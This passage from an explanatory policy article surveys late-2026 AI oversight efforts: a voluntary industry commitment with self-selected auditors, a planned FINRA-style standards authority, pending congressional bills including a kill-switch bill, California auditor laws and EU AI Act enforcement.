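xAI signed although it isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, which matters because its Grok model had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), although Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft attended the meeting.

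Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, provides for no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start. A broken promise could still have consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

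The administration has since filled in some details. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted a charter in October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that task force members met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

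These dates make the agreement easier to test than it was in September. By January, reporters can at least ask six companies who their auditor is. However, the reported milestones don't include publishing the auditor's findings, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting by a certain date can miss that date without breaking its commitment.

The company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Public companies hire their financial auditors on similar terms, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the auditors. Broadband Breakfast's profile of Bogen asks who will license AI auditors, a question the Joint Commitment doesn't settle.

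#### The planned standards authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more permanent body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information, as cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

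The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its decisions. The planned authority would begin without government power behind it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This account comes from *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting.

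The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. This could supply the common standard that the Joint Commitment lacks. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to do all the testing frontier models need.

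It also hadn't settled who could join or which models count as frontier. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers would then be subject to rules they had no part in writing, a complaint similar to Gomez's.

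A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The Forum already promotes common practices, so a new authority would add something only if it could test members, publish results or discipline those that fell short.

Giving the authority real power would raise a constitutional question that Frazier's title hints at. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise government power unsupervised. A voluntary authority would avoid this problem, but members could leave if they disliked a decision. If Congress made membership compulsory, the authority would need a federal agency to supervise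 it, which the companies originally asked for.

#### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would turn some of these promises into law. The largest developers would have to publish information about their models, maintain plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. OpenAI supports the bill, so at least one leading developer thinks its business could withstand compulsory audits.

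The bill's treatment of state laws has caused the most trouble. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. She hadn't published the new text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

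Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A single rulebook would be simpler for a company that serves the whole country. But if the single rule is weak, states can't strengthen it or test whether a stricter audit works. A federal minimum that states could exceed would be somewhat less simple, but it would allow both.

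The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, has clearer penalties. It would require covered companies to remain able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

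The bill's definitions are narrow, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it applies to systems companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A shutdown power would also do nothing about an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

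Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on another bill, according to a Reuters report cited by Infocom. It would let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety checks before release. The government would then decide whether to test a model, instead of the company, as it would under the American AI Security Act through reviews by the National Security Agency.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

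Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several of the proposals but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

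#### The states and the European Union

States may therefore act first. California has signed two laws on checking AI systems. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, which partly resembles Ball's proposal. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A company looking for an auditor under the Joint Commitment could choose one from that register, though the agreement does not require this.

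In November an expert group went further in its advice to Governor Gavin Newsom. It proposed that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California's legislature would have to enact these proposals. Federal preemption could limit such rules and other state laws, such as Illinois's audit law.

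The European Union already has more authority than any of the American designs would give a federal agency outside an emergency. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

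Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

The EU system also includes a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and civil society groups. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the law, because a developer that rejects the code must show another way of meeting the same duties.

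The law sets the duty and experts can revise the code as safeguards improve, which is an answer to the worry that legal rules can't keep up with technology. The combination hasn't yet been shown to work. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can keep its newest model out of Europe, which would deprive European users of its benefits without making anyone elsewhere safer.
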